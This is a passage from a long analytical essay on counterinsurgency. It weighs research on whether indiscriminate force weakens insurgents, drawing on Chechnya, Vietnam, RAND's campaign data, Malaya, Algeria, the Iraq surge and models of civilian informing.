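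Some of the victories didn't last either. Chechens appear four times on Zhukov's list, in revolts that began in 1920, 1940, 1994 and 1999. He counts a deportation as successful if no violence returns for ten years, so the 1944 deportation counts as a success even though Chechnya was at war with Moscow again fifty years later.

The North Caucasus, the region that includes Chechnya, has since become much less violent. Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* reports 525 people killed or wounded there in 2014 and about 260 in 2015. RealClearWorld's *Russia's Qualified Success Fighting Insurgency* (2021) agrees that Russia defeated the insurgency at home, but argues that it did so partly by displacing the conflict to Syria, where Russian citizens who had joined the jihadists still regarded Russia as a target.

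## Does indiscriminate force weaken insurgents?

Russia used two kinds of force in Chechnya. *Selective violence* targets individuals for what they did, as when soldiers arrest a man who planted a mine. *Indiscriminate violence* targets people for where they live or who they are, as when soldiers shell the man's village. The distinction doesn't depend on scale. One shell fired blindly into a market is indiscriminate, while a secret police force that shoots a thousand known rebels is using selective violence. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, so if such attacks defeat insurgents, obeying the law puts a government at a disadvantage. Siroky and Dzutsati note that most scholars and strategists think selective violence works better.

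### Why punishing everyone could help the rebels

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas set out the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). It starts from a problem every rebel recruiter faces. If the rebels win, their supporters benefit whether or not they fought, but those who fight may die. So even a villager who hates the government has good reason to leave the fighting to others.

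Selective violence leaves villagers a reason to stay out of the war, because those who do are fairly safe, but indiscriminate violence removes that reason. In an invented example, a guerrilla has a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year and a villager who stays at home has a 1 per cent chance. If the army starts shelling villages and the risk at home rises to 12 per cent, it becomes safer to join the guerrillas, who have guns, lookouts and hiding places. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher later wrote that people may rebel "not in spite of the risk but in order to better manage it." Many victims also want revenge, but even those who don't have this reason to join.

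Rebels can exploit an army's poor information by attacking from a village they do not control, so that the army takes revenge on people who might have supported it.

The argument fails if the rebels cannot protect anyone. Joining them then only adds to the danger, and a villager's best hope may be to side with the army, however badly it has behaved. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, mentions villages in Algeria that went over to the government, and others in Guatemala that formed armed patrols to keep the rebels out. He adds that the violence may itself weaken the rebels, since an army that empties the countryside also removes the people who feed them and pay them taxes.

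Kalyvas's book cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which indiscriminate violence provoked more resistance. Lyall thinks much of this kind of evidence is unreliable. Researchers interview people who joined the rebels after an atrocity, but seldom hear from those who thought about joining and were too frightened. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. After German tanks razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in 1941, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. The increase came from existing bands splitting up rather than from new recruits, because the Germans had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups.

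### Shelling in Chechnya

To avoid these problems, Lyall looked for villages that the Russian army had shelled more or less by accident. Between June 2000 and December 2005, two Russian bases in Chechnya fired on settlements within their guns' range of 30 kilometres. He identified 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people. The base at Shali was responsible for 71 per cent of them. It followed a doctrine called harassment and interdiction, firing at random times, without any sign of the enemy, to make guerrillas afraid to move. Lyall attributes the rest, from the base at Khankala, mainly to drunkenness and mistakes. One Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay" and start drinking again.

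Russian shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. Lyall matched the village hit in each strike with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, altitude, nearby garrisons, recent rebel attacks and recent Russian raids. He then counted rebel attacks in both.

| Average number of rebel attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
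| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The shelling therefore seems to have prevented about half an attack per strike, or 24 per cent of the earlier number, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 40 per cent. The rebels do not seem to have moved to neighbouring villages, because attacks fell by about 7 per cent in the villages around the shelled ones and by 6 per cent around the others. There is also no sign of delayed revenge within the 90 days. The first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks, and became less likely as time passed.

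Lyall warns against using a 90-day result to predict who will win a war. He also had no gentler Russian campaign to compare the shelling with, so a different approach might have reduced attacks further. The villages that escaped the shells were still in a brutal war, in which about 5,000 people disappeared during raids. If Russian conduct made Chechens everywhere more willing to fight, attacks would have risen in both shelled and unshelled villages, and comparing them would not reveal the increase.

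### Bombing in Vietnam

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reached the opposite conclusion about American bombing, using the way hamlet scores were rounded. From 1969, American advisers in South Vietnam regularly answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned most of the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into a single grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Air force planners saw only the grade. Because a score of 4.49 became a 4 and 4.51 became a 5, two almost identical hamlets could get different grades.

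Planners were more likely to bomb hamlets with worse grades. In the quarter after the computer produced the grades, the share of months with air or artillery strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, compared with an average share of 28 per cent. The two groups had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners, falling below a threshold made no difference to the bombing.

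Dell and Querubin used these comparisons to estimate the effect on a hamlet of receiving the average number of strikes, rather than none, between the first grading and the American withdrawal in 1973.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
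| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The village squads consisted of part-time fighters who lived there, so the increase suggests that bombing created new guerrillas and didn't just attract existing ones from elsewhere. Bombing also led to more bombing, because a hamlet that became less secure got a worse grade the next time and was then bombed more. But these estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points, and the increase in attacks narrowly misses statistical significance.

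The method measures only the effect of bombing that depended on the grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it anyway, so those strikes do not affect the results. Dell and Querubin therefore measured the effect of bombing with poor information, which is the situation Kalyvas had in mind.

They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army ran one and relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines ran the other and relied more on their village platoons and on paying for local services. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This is weaker evidence than the bombing result, because the two services may have differed in other ways and the comparison cannot separate the effect of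 less firepower from that of more aid.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is Kalyvas's condition about protection. Between 10,000 and 12,000 Chechens had fought the Russian invasion in 1999, but by 2005 only 500 to 750 active fighters remained, in a war that had tied down nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers. So few fighters could hardly defend a village against artillery. The Viet Cong had a political network across much of the countryside and the North Vietnamese army behind them, so joining them offered more protection. But the contrast in strength is less clear than these facts suggest, because by the time of Dell and Querubin's data the Viet Cong fully controlled only about 3 per cent of hamlets.

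The two studies also measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, while Dell and Querubin's clearest results concern recruitment and political organisation, and their result for attacks is one of the weakest. A frightened village might produce more guerrillas who fight less for a while, so both studies could be right about the same village.

Dell and Querubin found that security had already worsened in the quarter after the bombing, a period about as long as Lyall's 90 days. So even if bombing frightens people at first and angers them later, that doesn't explain why these studies reached different results.

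Perhaps bombs also cause more resentment when foreigners drop them. Dell and Querubin cite Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), who found that Afghan civilians turned towards the Taliban after government or allied forces harmed them, but did not turn away from it as much when it harmed them. However, many Chechens saw the Russians as foreigners too. Two wars are not enough to choose between these explanations, and other research is just as mixed. Condra and colleagues (2010) found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents led to more insurgent violence over the following months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq.

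### The record of whole campaigns

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) compares whole wars instead of villages, using 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. The researchers set aside 12, mostly because they thought the end of colonial rule or apartheid had decided the outcome. In 44 of the remaining 59, the "iron fist" campaigns, the government concentrated on killing or capturing insurgents. In the other 15, the "motive-focused" campaigns, it gave at least equal attention to the reasons people were rebelling. Governments won 32 per cent of the iron-fist campaigns and 73 per cent of the motive-focused ones.

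These rates imply 25 victories, but another table in the same volume lists 28. Even if all three extra victories came from iron-fist campaigns, the success rate for those campaigns would rise only to 39 per cent.

An army can wage an iron-fist campaign without indiscriminate force by hunting guerrillas within the law, but RAND reports that these campaigns almost always involved atrocities or similar conduct. The approach RAND calls "crush them", which combined collective punishment with escalating repression, is closer to indiscriminate force. Of the 33 governments that used it, 10 won. If RAND's total of 28 victories is correct, 18 of the other 26 governments won.

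In a discussion on Small Wars Journal's *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013), John Fishel, who teaches a class on small wars, objected that the researchers had not tested whether their results could be due to chance. Chance is probably not the main problem, because if the two kinds of campaign were equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as the one between 32 and 73 per cent would appear only about 1 per cent of the time.

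Another reader called the coding subjective, and this objection is harder to answer. RAND also scored each government by counting its good practices, from a list of 15, and subtracting its bad ones, from a list of 11. Every government with a positive score won, and every government with a negative score lost. A perfect result across 59 complicated wars suggests that the scores partly reflect hindsight. For example, one of the good practices is establishing secure areas and then expanding them, which is close to a description of winning.

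Selection effects could also explain much of the gap, since a government with the money and competence to reform itself might have won without doing so. The figures are good evidence that brutality does not reliably bring victory, but much weaker evidence that brutal governments would have won if they had behaved better.

RAND's earlier study of 30 insurgencies found that repression could win phases of a war but generally did not bring lasting success. This is compatible with Lyall's finding that shelling reduced attacks for three months.

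### The case for coercion

Jacqueline Hazelton argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments seldom win by reforming themselves or earning popular support. In her account, they first make deals with elites who could help or harm them, such as local strongmen, rival politicians and rebel commanders willing to change sides. These elites supply fighters and information in return for money, posts or freedom to run their own districts as they like. The government then uses force to control civilians and cut the insurgents off from food, money and recruits, while its army wears them down. Greece, for example, removed hundreds of thousands of villagers from the mountains during its civil war in the late 1940s, depriving communist guerrillas of much of their support. Hazelton also applies the theory to Malaya, which most writers treat as a model of restraint.

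Some of RAND's figures support her. In 14 campaigns, the government cut the insurgents' supplies of recruits, weapons, money and other practical help although the insurgents kept their popular support, and it won 12. In three others, most people supported the government but it failed to interrupt these supplies, and it lost all three. On this evidence, popularity matters less than stopping guns and recruits from reaching the insurgents.

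But Hazelton's argument is only partly a defence of indiscriminate violence. Bribing a warlord or rationing rice harms civilians far less than shelling them, and some of these measures may be lawful. She also concentrates on campaigns that most writers count as successes, so it is hard to tell whether governments that lost used less coercion.

Alexander Downes argues more directly in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007) that mass violence can defeat guerrillas. He thinks it can work when the population that supports them is small, the territory is small enough to control, and the guerrillas cannot get help or refuge from outside. The army can then kill or imprison so many supporters that the survivors' anger no longer matters. His main example is the Boer War, in which Britain burned farms and moved women and children into camps, so that the Boers still fighting ran out of food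 and feared for their families. The same policy would have been much harder in South Vietnam, which had more than 15 million people and long borders with Laos and Cambodia.

Zhukov's later research extends his conclusion about moderate repression beyond the Soviet deportations. According to Inkstick Media's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, he examined violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and checked the results against 71 other countries. Governments that used some repression, but too little to stop the rebels fighting back, appeared to fare worst. Districts where the government used no violence had very few rebel attacks the following month, though many of them were probably already peaceful.

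If Downes and Zhukov are right, brutality works best for governments that already dominate their opponents. Those governments are also the most likely to have other ways of winning, so anyone judging by the cases where mass violence succeeds may overestimate what a law-abiding government gives up by refusing to use it.

Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009 is the usual modern example of victory through brutality. The Tigers had fought for decades for a separate Tamil state in the island's north and east. In the last months of the war, the army trapped them on a shrinking strip of coast with several hundred thousand civilians. It shelled areas it had declared safe for civilians and hit hospitals. The Tigers used the civilians as a shield and shot some who tried to escape. A United Nations panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died. The government won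 completely, and the Tigers have not returned to war.

But the worst of the killing came after the Tigers had lost most of their territory. Their eastern commander, known as Karuna, had broken away in 2004 with thousands of fighters and later sided with the government, much as Hazelton's theory would suggest. The navy had sunk the ships that brought in their weapons, and the Sri Lankan army had grown much larger. It also knew where to find the Tigers, because they were trying to hold ground with trenches and artillery. Sri Lanka's earlier brutality had helped to create the Tigers' army, which it then spent 26 years fighting. In July 1983, mobs murdered Tamils in Colombo and other towns while many police and soldiers stood by or joined in, and young Tamils then joined the armed groups in large numbers.

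## What do Malaya, Algeria and Iraq show about restraint and brutality?

Britain in Malaya, France in Algeria and the United States in Iraq all broke important rules. Britain won the most complete victory of the three, after forcing about a tenth of Malaya's population to move. Soldiers and politicians simplify this record when they cite Britain's victory as proof that restraint works, France's defeat as a warning against torture, and the fall in violence in Iraq in 2007 as evidence that a heavy-handed army can change its methods in time.

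### Malaya, 1948 to 1960

In the 1940s Malaya had about 5.3 million people, of whom 49 per cent were Malay, 38 per cent Chinese and 11 per cent Indian. Its tin and rubber made it valuable to Britain. They earned up to a third of the dollar income of the sterling area, a currency bloc made up mostly of Britain and its empire, according to EHM's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, part of a website on Malaya's economic history.

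In June 1948 communist guerrillas in Malaya killed three European planters, and the government declared a state of emergency. Most of the guerrillas were Chinese. The constitution denied the Chinese full citizenship, and many lived as squatters on land they could not own. At the war's peak in 1951 and 1952, 7,000 to 8,000 armed insurgents faced 40,000 troops, more than 70,000 police and over 250,000 Home Guards, according to Military Books Australia's *The Malayan Emergency* (2022), a summary of a book by the historian Karl Hack. The government side had at least 45 men for each guerrilla, though many of the Home Guards were poorly armed villagers.

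The colonial government wrote its own emergency regulations, so much of what it did was legal. The regulations removed most of the rules of proof and let the government detain people without trial, deport them, punish whole communities and move villages by force. RAND reports that by the end of 1948 the police had detained 1,779 known or suspected communists and sympathisers and deported 637 of them to China. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions did not bind Britain for most of the war, because Britain did not ratify the conventions until 1957.

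Some soldiers went beyond even these powers. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards killed 24 unarmed Chinese villagers at Batang Kali. The government said the men had been trying to escape, but several of the guardsmen later said this was false. Nobody was prosecuted, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court declined to order a public inquiry.

For two years the army burned villages and swept the jungle in large formations, with little success. In 1950 a new director of operations, Harold Briggs, set out to separate the guerrillas from the people who fed them. Under the Briggs Plan, the government moved Chinese squatters into guarded settlements, later called New Villages, and grouped plantation workers into compounds it could defend. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (Stubbs, 2025) cites an estimate that 573,000 people eventually lived in 480 of these villages.

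Gerald Templer took over in February 1952, with civil and military authority. He offered large rewards for information, brought elections and clinics to the New Villages, and opened citizenship to people born in Malaya. He is the general most associated with the phrase "hearts and minds". But when guerrillas killed a repair party near Tanjong Malim that March, Templer confined the townspeople to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration.

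There was little fighting after 1954. Malaya became independent in 1957 under an elected alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties, and the emergency ended three years later. Britain gave up the colony, as it had promised, but left a friendly government that protected British businesses. The communists resumed their insurgency in the late 1960s, with much less success, and signed a peace agreement in 1989.

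### What won in Malaya?

Hack gives most of the credit to resettlement. He argues that it decisively weakened the insurgency between the summers of 1951 and 1952, before Templer's reforms could have had much effect. In October 1951 the communist leaders ordered their followers to use less violence and do more political work, which gave the army the initiative. Their leader, Chin Peng, later said that the fenced and guarded villages had created a "crisis of survival."

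Stubbs doubts that the fences were in place. By the end of 1952 the government had installed perimeter lighting at only 17 of the 180 New Villages that needed it, and some Home Guards had only batons. Of the nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, more than half gave dislike of the party's policies as their reason, most of the others cited internal quarrels or hopelessness, and none mentioned hunger. Stubbs also points out that Chin Peng had a motive for blaming the Briggs Plan, since the alternative was to blame his own leadership.

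In that alternative account, the guerrillas defeated themselves. They slashed rubber trees, burned buses, took people's identity cards and murdered Chinese villagers who would not help them. They lost support among the Chinese, the only community likely to back them, and most Malays and Indians had never supported them. They also received no weapons or supplies from abroad. Meanwhile, the Korean War quadrupled the price of rubber and doubled that of tin, so the government could pay for resettlement on a scale that Briggs had not thought possible. Stubbs concludes that no single cause was enough.

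Two other historians dispute the war's reputation for restraint. Huw Bennett argues that until about December 1949 the army deliberately tried to frighten Chinese civilians into supporting the government, through mass arrests, the destruction of property and loose controls on shooting. He argues that officials let civilian deaths mount because intelligence reports suggested that the policy was working. Those reports were probably wrong, since most historians think the government was losing ground by early 1950. Paul Dixon argues that "hearts and minds" is a misleading name for a campaign that was so coercive and broke the law.

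These historians disagree about which measures mattered, but they all describe a coercive campaign, so Jacqueline Hazelton's reading of Malaya as a victory for coercion is less unusual than it sounds. But the harshest phase, in 1948 and 1949, was also the least successful, which is a problem for her reading. Later the government became better at choosing whom to hurt, and it gave the Chinese some reasons to accept its rule. The evidence doesn't show which of these changes mattered more.

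People who had served in Malaya doubted that others could copy the campaign. Small Wars Journal's *Malaya* (2012) describes a 1962 meeting where a British brigadier warned against generalising from it, and a colonel attributed its success to a loyal police force and the promise of self-government. However, Hack, in *Extracting Counterinsurgency lessons*, thinks the campaign's general principles could still guide policy in Afghanistan.

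### Algeria, 1954 to 1962

France also moved rural people into camps, on a larger scale. By 1959 it had displaced more than two million Algerians, roughly a fifth of the population. The camps were overcrowded and badly kept, and RAND judges their effects to have been mixed. Since the same policy accompanied a victory in Malaya and a defeat in Algeria, resettlement alone can't have decided either war.

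Algeria was legally part of France. About 8.4 million Muslims lived there alongside nearly a million European settlers, who owned most of the land and dominated politics. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954 with about 300 guerrillas, and most Muslims ignored its call to arms.

The war in Algeria grew through reprisals. In August 1955 the FLN massacred 123 people around Philippeville. French forces killed 1,273 guerrillas and villagers in return, and soldiers, police and settler vigilantes then killed thousands more, most of them innocent. The French government abolished the Algerian Assembly and ruled by decree, which gave the army almost complete power. Within a year the French force had grown from 150,000 to 400,000.

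In September 1956 the FLN began bombing cafés and other public places in Algiers, partly to provoke France into overreacting. In January 1957 the government put paratroopers in charge of the city. They arrested whole neighbourhoods, tortured prisoners with electric shocks and near-drowning, and secretly killed many of them. France had ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1951, whose Article 3 forbade all this, but French officials insisted for decades that they had been restoring order and not fighting a war.

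The army still needed permission to confine suspects. Paul Teitgen, the senior civilian official responsible for the police in Algiers, had to sign the orders. This created a record of what the army was doing but gave him no power to stop it. He signed about 24,000 orders, found that some 3,000 of the prisoners had disappeared, and resigned.

The paratroopers destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers within the year. Historians disagree about whether torture produced the information they needed. Other French successes did not depend on torture. Electric fences and minefields along the Tunisian border kept about 20,000 guerrillas out of Algeria for the rest of the war, and helicopter-borne troops broke up the FLN's mountain bases from late 1958.

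By then France was losing the political contest. Moderate Muslims moved towards the FLN, newspapers in Paris published accounts of torture, and the United Nations repeatedly debated the war. In May 1958 settlers and army officers, fearing that the government would negotiate, seized power in Algiers and threatened to march on Paris. Charles de Gaulle returned to office to prevent a civil war. In September 1959 he offered Algerians self-determination. Four generals then tried to overthrow him, and a terrorist group of settlers and officers carried out up to 120 attacks a day in Algeria to wreck the peace talks.

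Algeria became independent in July 1962. France kept a naval base and its desert test sites for some years, but nearly all the settlers fled. Many Algerians who had fought for France could not leave, and other Algerians killed them in large numbers. RAND puts the war's dead at about 17,500 French soldiers and between 200,000 and a million Muslims.

The historian Alistair Horne thought that revulsion at French interrogation methods in Algeria probably did more than anything else to defeat France. RAND also reports the opposite view, that no method could have held a colony for long against a determined independence movement in those decades. The history of France's other colonies supports the second view. Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956 and most of French Africa in 1960, though France fought no campaign like the Battle of Algiers in any of them. The Algerian settlers' refusal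 to share power would also have made a compromise hard to reach even if the army had behaved perfectly.

It is easier to show that French brutality in Algeria failed to achieve what France wanted. The army gained the military advantage that torture was supposed to secure, but it still could not persuade Algerians to remain French. Giving soldiers control over police work and politics also produced officers who were willing to attack their own government, a harm that would not show up in a count of guerrilla attacks.

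### Iraq before the surge

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and governed it as an occupying power until June 2004, so the Geneva Conventions clearly applied. In April 2004 American television showed photographs of American soldiers stripping, threatening and sexually humiliating prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, the most senior of them a staff sergeant.

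Nobody knows how many people joined the Iraqi insurgency because of the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces in Iraq, later wrote that nearly every first-time jihadist his forces met said Abu Ghraib had first moved him to act. But this evidence excludes people who saw the photographs of the abuse and did not take up arms. Major uprisings in Fallujah and several Shia cities had already begun in April 2004, before the photographs appeared later that month.

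In December 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps published a counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24, which put restraint at the centre of official doctrine. It warned that an operation that kills five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage leads fifty more to join. It described French torture in Algeria under the heading "Lose Moral Legitimacy, Lose the War" and presented police training in Malaya as an example to follow. It recommended 20 troops for every 1,000 civilians, which would have meant 600,000 troops for Iraq's 30 million people.

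The United States had far fewer than that number. In late 2006, about 100 American soldiers and more than 1,500 Iraqi civilians were dying each month. Sunni insurgents were fighting the Americans, Sunnis and Shias were fighting each other, and al-Qaida in Iraq, an extreme Sunni group, was attacking almost everyone. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the "surge", which added about 30,000 troops. The new commander, David Petraeus, who had overseen the Army's work on the manual, moved soldiers from large bases into small posts among the population and told them to protect civilians.

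At the same time, many Sunni insurgents were changing sides. Tribal leaders in Anbar province, tired of al-Qaida's killings and its seizure of their smuggling income, had made a deal with a local American commander in autumn 2006. This movement, the Awakening, spread during 2007. The Americans called the fighters the Sons of Iraq and paid them $300 a month each. There were 100,000 of them by the end of the year. Civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to about 500 in December.

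### Troops, deals or both?

In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to find out which of these changes had reduced the violence. They used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers, mostly American, who had served in different parts of the country.

Before the Awakening, Sunni groups tried to break with al-Qaida at least four times between 2004 and early 2006, and each attempt collapsed. The Albu Nimr tribe offered to help in 2004, but the Americans could spare only about a dozen soldiers to work with it, and al-Qaida killed many of its men. In late 2005 seventeen elders in Anbar formed a council and sent recruits to the police. Al-Qaida bombed a recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and murdered nearly half the elders within weeks. The Awakening survived similar attacks because extra troops and new tactics put American soldiers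 close enough to help.

They then asked whether the troops would have succeeded without the deals. In 38 areas where they knew when the local Sons of Iraq had started work, they compared how fast violence changed in the three months before that date and the three months after, as a percentage of the area's worst month. On average, it fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before and 5.8 after. They estimate that at the earlier pace, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left in July 2008.

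| When the Sons of Iraq started in the area | Areas | Areas where the trend improved more afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2007 | 18 | 14 |
| August 2007 or later | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 24 |

The second row, calculated from the published totals, weakens the case. In the later areas the trend was as likely to get worse as to improve, and violence fell no faster on average after the deals than before them. Many of the early deals came shortly before violence peaked across the country, so a steeper fall would have followed them whatever had caused the national decline. The overall result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the deals had made no difference and each area's trend were equally likely to improve or get worse, 24 or more of the 38 would still improve about 7 per cent of the time.

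Biddle and colleagues offer explanations for most of the exceptions. Some areas had far more troops than the Americans could have sent everywhere, and others had been fairly quiet or contained little but a supply road. They count only three areas as clear evidence that troops alone were enough. Their conclusion that troops and deals each depended on the other remains the most plausible explanation, though the four failed attempts are better evidence for it than the trend lines.

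Others think the surge gets too much credit. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, used the same kind of incident reports and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US “Surge” in Iraq?* adds that the Shias had won the civil war and their largest militia, the Mahdi Army, declared a ceasefire. Biddle and colleagues reply that the militia was still advancing through Sunni districts of Baghdad when the killing fell, with perhaps half of the city's Sunni heartland left to take. A blog post on Musings on Iraq, *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012), objects that Biddle and colleagues misread the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory.

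This evidence does not isolate the effect of restraint. The new tactics and the new troops arrived together, so Biddle and colleagues could not separate their effects. Some surge brigades also used a great deal of firepower. The Sunnis who changed sides wanted protection from al-Qaida, and often from the Iraqi government too. There is no sign that better public services or more courteous treatment had won over a large group of undecided civilians.

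Restraint may have helped indirectly, since a tribe is unlikely to ask soldiers for protection if it fears them more than al-Qaida. Al-Qaida's brutality certainly mattered. For three years the group controlled the tribes by killing anyone who defected, and it lost that control when someone else could keep defectors alive.

### The return of the Islamic State

The Sons of Iraq had made a deal with American officers, and Nouri al-Maliki's Shia-led government never much liked the deal. The government had promised them jobs in the security forces or civil service, but many never got one, and the police arrested some of their leaders. The last American troops left on 18 December 2011. The next day, the authorities issued an arrest warrant for the country's Sunni vice-president. In April 2013, security forces killed dozens of people at a Sunni protest camp in Hawija.

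Al-Qaida in Iraq, which now called itself the Islamic State, had survived underground. It gained territory, weapons and recruits in Syria's civil war and took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. Later that year it murdered hundreds of members of the Albu Nimr, the tribe that had offered to fight it ten years earlier.

Malaya's settlement lasted better than Iraq's, probably because the politicians who made it went on to govern. Malay and Chinese leaders formed their alliance before independence and needed each other's votes to win elections. In Iraq, the United States made the promises and then withdrew. But Maliki's conduct can't fully explain the rise of the Islamic State, which might have remained a small terrorist group without the Syrian war.

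### Comparing the three wars

| | Malaya | Algeria | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's forces at their height | 40,000 troops, over 70,000 police, over 250,000 Home Guards | More than 500,000 French troops, plus Algerian auxiliaries | About 185,000 foreign troops and 360,000 Iraqi soldiers and police |
| Opponents | 7,000–8,000 guerrillas, mostly from the Chinese minority, with no foreign supplier | The FLN, drawn from the Muslim majority, with bases in Tunisia and Morocco | Sunni insurgents, al-Qaida in Iraq and Shia militias |
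| Harshest conduct by the state | Detention without trial, forced resettlement, Batang Kali | Systematic torture, disappearances, mass reprisals, forced resettlement | Abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib |
| What ended or reduced the fighting | Resettlement, rebel mistakes, citizenship, promise of independence | French decision to negotiate and leave | Extra troops, new tactics and deals with Sunni insurgents |
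| What the state kept | A friendly independent government | A base and test sites for a few years | An elected Iraqi government, which lost Mosul in 2014 |

Malaya and Algeria differ in at least four ways that could each explain why Britain won and France lost. In Malaya, Britain had promised to leave, its opponents came from a minority and received no weapons or supplies from abroad, and British forces used torture less than French forces did in Algeria. We can't tell from two wars which of these differences mattered. Adding Iraq doesn't help much, because it differs from both in almost every way.

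Malaya refutes the idea that harsh measures against civilians always lose wars, and Algeria refutes the idea that a state willing to torture will get its way. None of the three wars can show how a state that kept strictly to the law would have done, because no such state fought in them.

The choice of cases also matters. If Kenya replaced Malaya in the table, the British record would seem to support brutality. RAND credits "repressive, indiscriminate, and overwhelming force" with breaking the Mau Mau revolt there by 1956, but Kenya became independent seven years later.

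## How much does public cooperation help a law-bound defender?

People who live among guerrillas or gangsters often know who they are. In 2006, a Shia sheikh at a council meeting in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar said that the insurgents "don't pop up from the ground", and told his Sunni colleagues that some of them knew who the fighters were. American troops were strong enough to arrest such men but did not have their names. A state that keeps to the law may get more of this information than one that doesn't, which would make up for some of what it loses through restraint.

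### The decision to inform

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011), which quotes the sheikh, turns this idea into a mathematical model. The government chooses how much to spend on services, such as clinics and courts, and how hard to hunt the rebels. At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. Civilians see both sides' choices and then decide whether to tell the government what they know. If they say nothing, the government cannot gain control of the area, however many soldiers it sends.

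In the fullest version of the model, a community informs when

g + v > n + r + s

Here *g* is the value of the services people will receive if the government takes control, and *v* is the harm they will suffer from rebel violence if it doesn't. On the other side, *n* is how much they prefer rebel rule for its own sake, *r* is the reprisals they expect for informing, and *s* is the value of any services the rebels provide.

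The rebels therefore have to limit their attacks, because too many will lead people to inform on them. Even a government that does not care about anyone's health has a reason to open clinics, because they can encourage people to inform. But services have this effect only if they depend on the government controlling the town. In a 2010 survey of 210 American officers and officials in Afghanistan who could approve small aid projects, 61 per cent said they would halt a project if local people gave more support to the insurgents.

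The model also supports rules that limit harm. Suppose a share *d* of the harm from fighting continues after the government takes control, perhaps because its troops fire carelessly. Informing then spares people only (1 − *d*) × *v*. As *d* approaches 1, they are no safer under the government than under the rebels, and the rebels can attack as often as they like without driving anyone to inform.

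Berman and colleagues treat the community as a single person. For one villager, the same reasoning comes down to a simpler condition:

expected gain from informing > chance of exposure × cost of reprisal

In an invented example, a villager values the added safety from giving a tip at $300 and considers the rebels' revenge as bad as losing $100,000. With a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the expected cost is $1,000, so she keeps quiet. A $500 reward raises her gain to $800, which is still too little. An anonymous phone line that cuts the chance of exposure to 0.2 per cent lowers the expected cost to $200, so she informs even without a reward.

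The reward could even raise her risk of exposure. If her neighbours notice the money and the chance of exposure doubles to 2 per cent, the government has to pay her more than $1,700 instead of about $700. Berman and colleagues likewise point out that payments undermine an informer's anonymity. Once exposure is very rare, though, protection can remove little further risk, and a reward may do more. The villager's $300 may also be an overestimate, because a neighbour's tip would make her just as safe.

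### Aid and violence in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model using data on about $3 billion that American commanders in Iraq spent on local projects, such as rubbish collection, between 2004 and 2008. Districts that received more money had more violence, since commanders sent it to places that were already violent. To avoid this selection effect, the researchers looked at changes within each district from one half-year to the next.

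In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar of spending per resident was associated with 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.7. The average over the whole war was 59 attacks, so an extra $10 per resident would have prevented roughly a quarter of the average number. Before 2007 the spending had no detectable effect. Projects costing up to $50,000 reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones, perhaps because junior officers who knew the area could choose the smaller projects. The big reconstruction programmes, which took about 90 per cent of the money, did not reduce violence.

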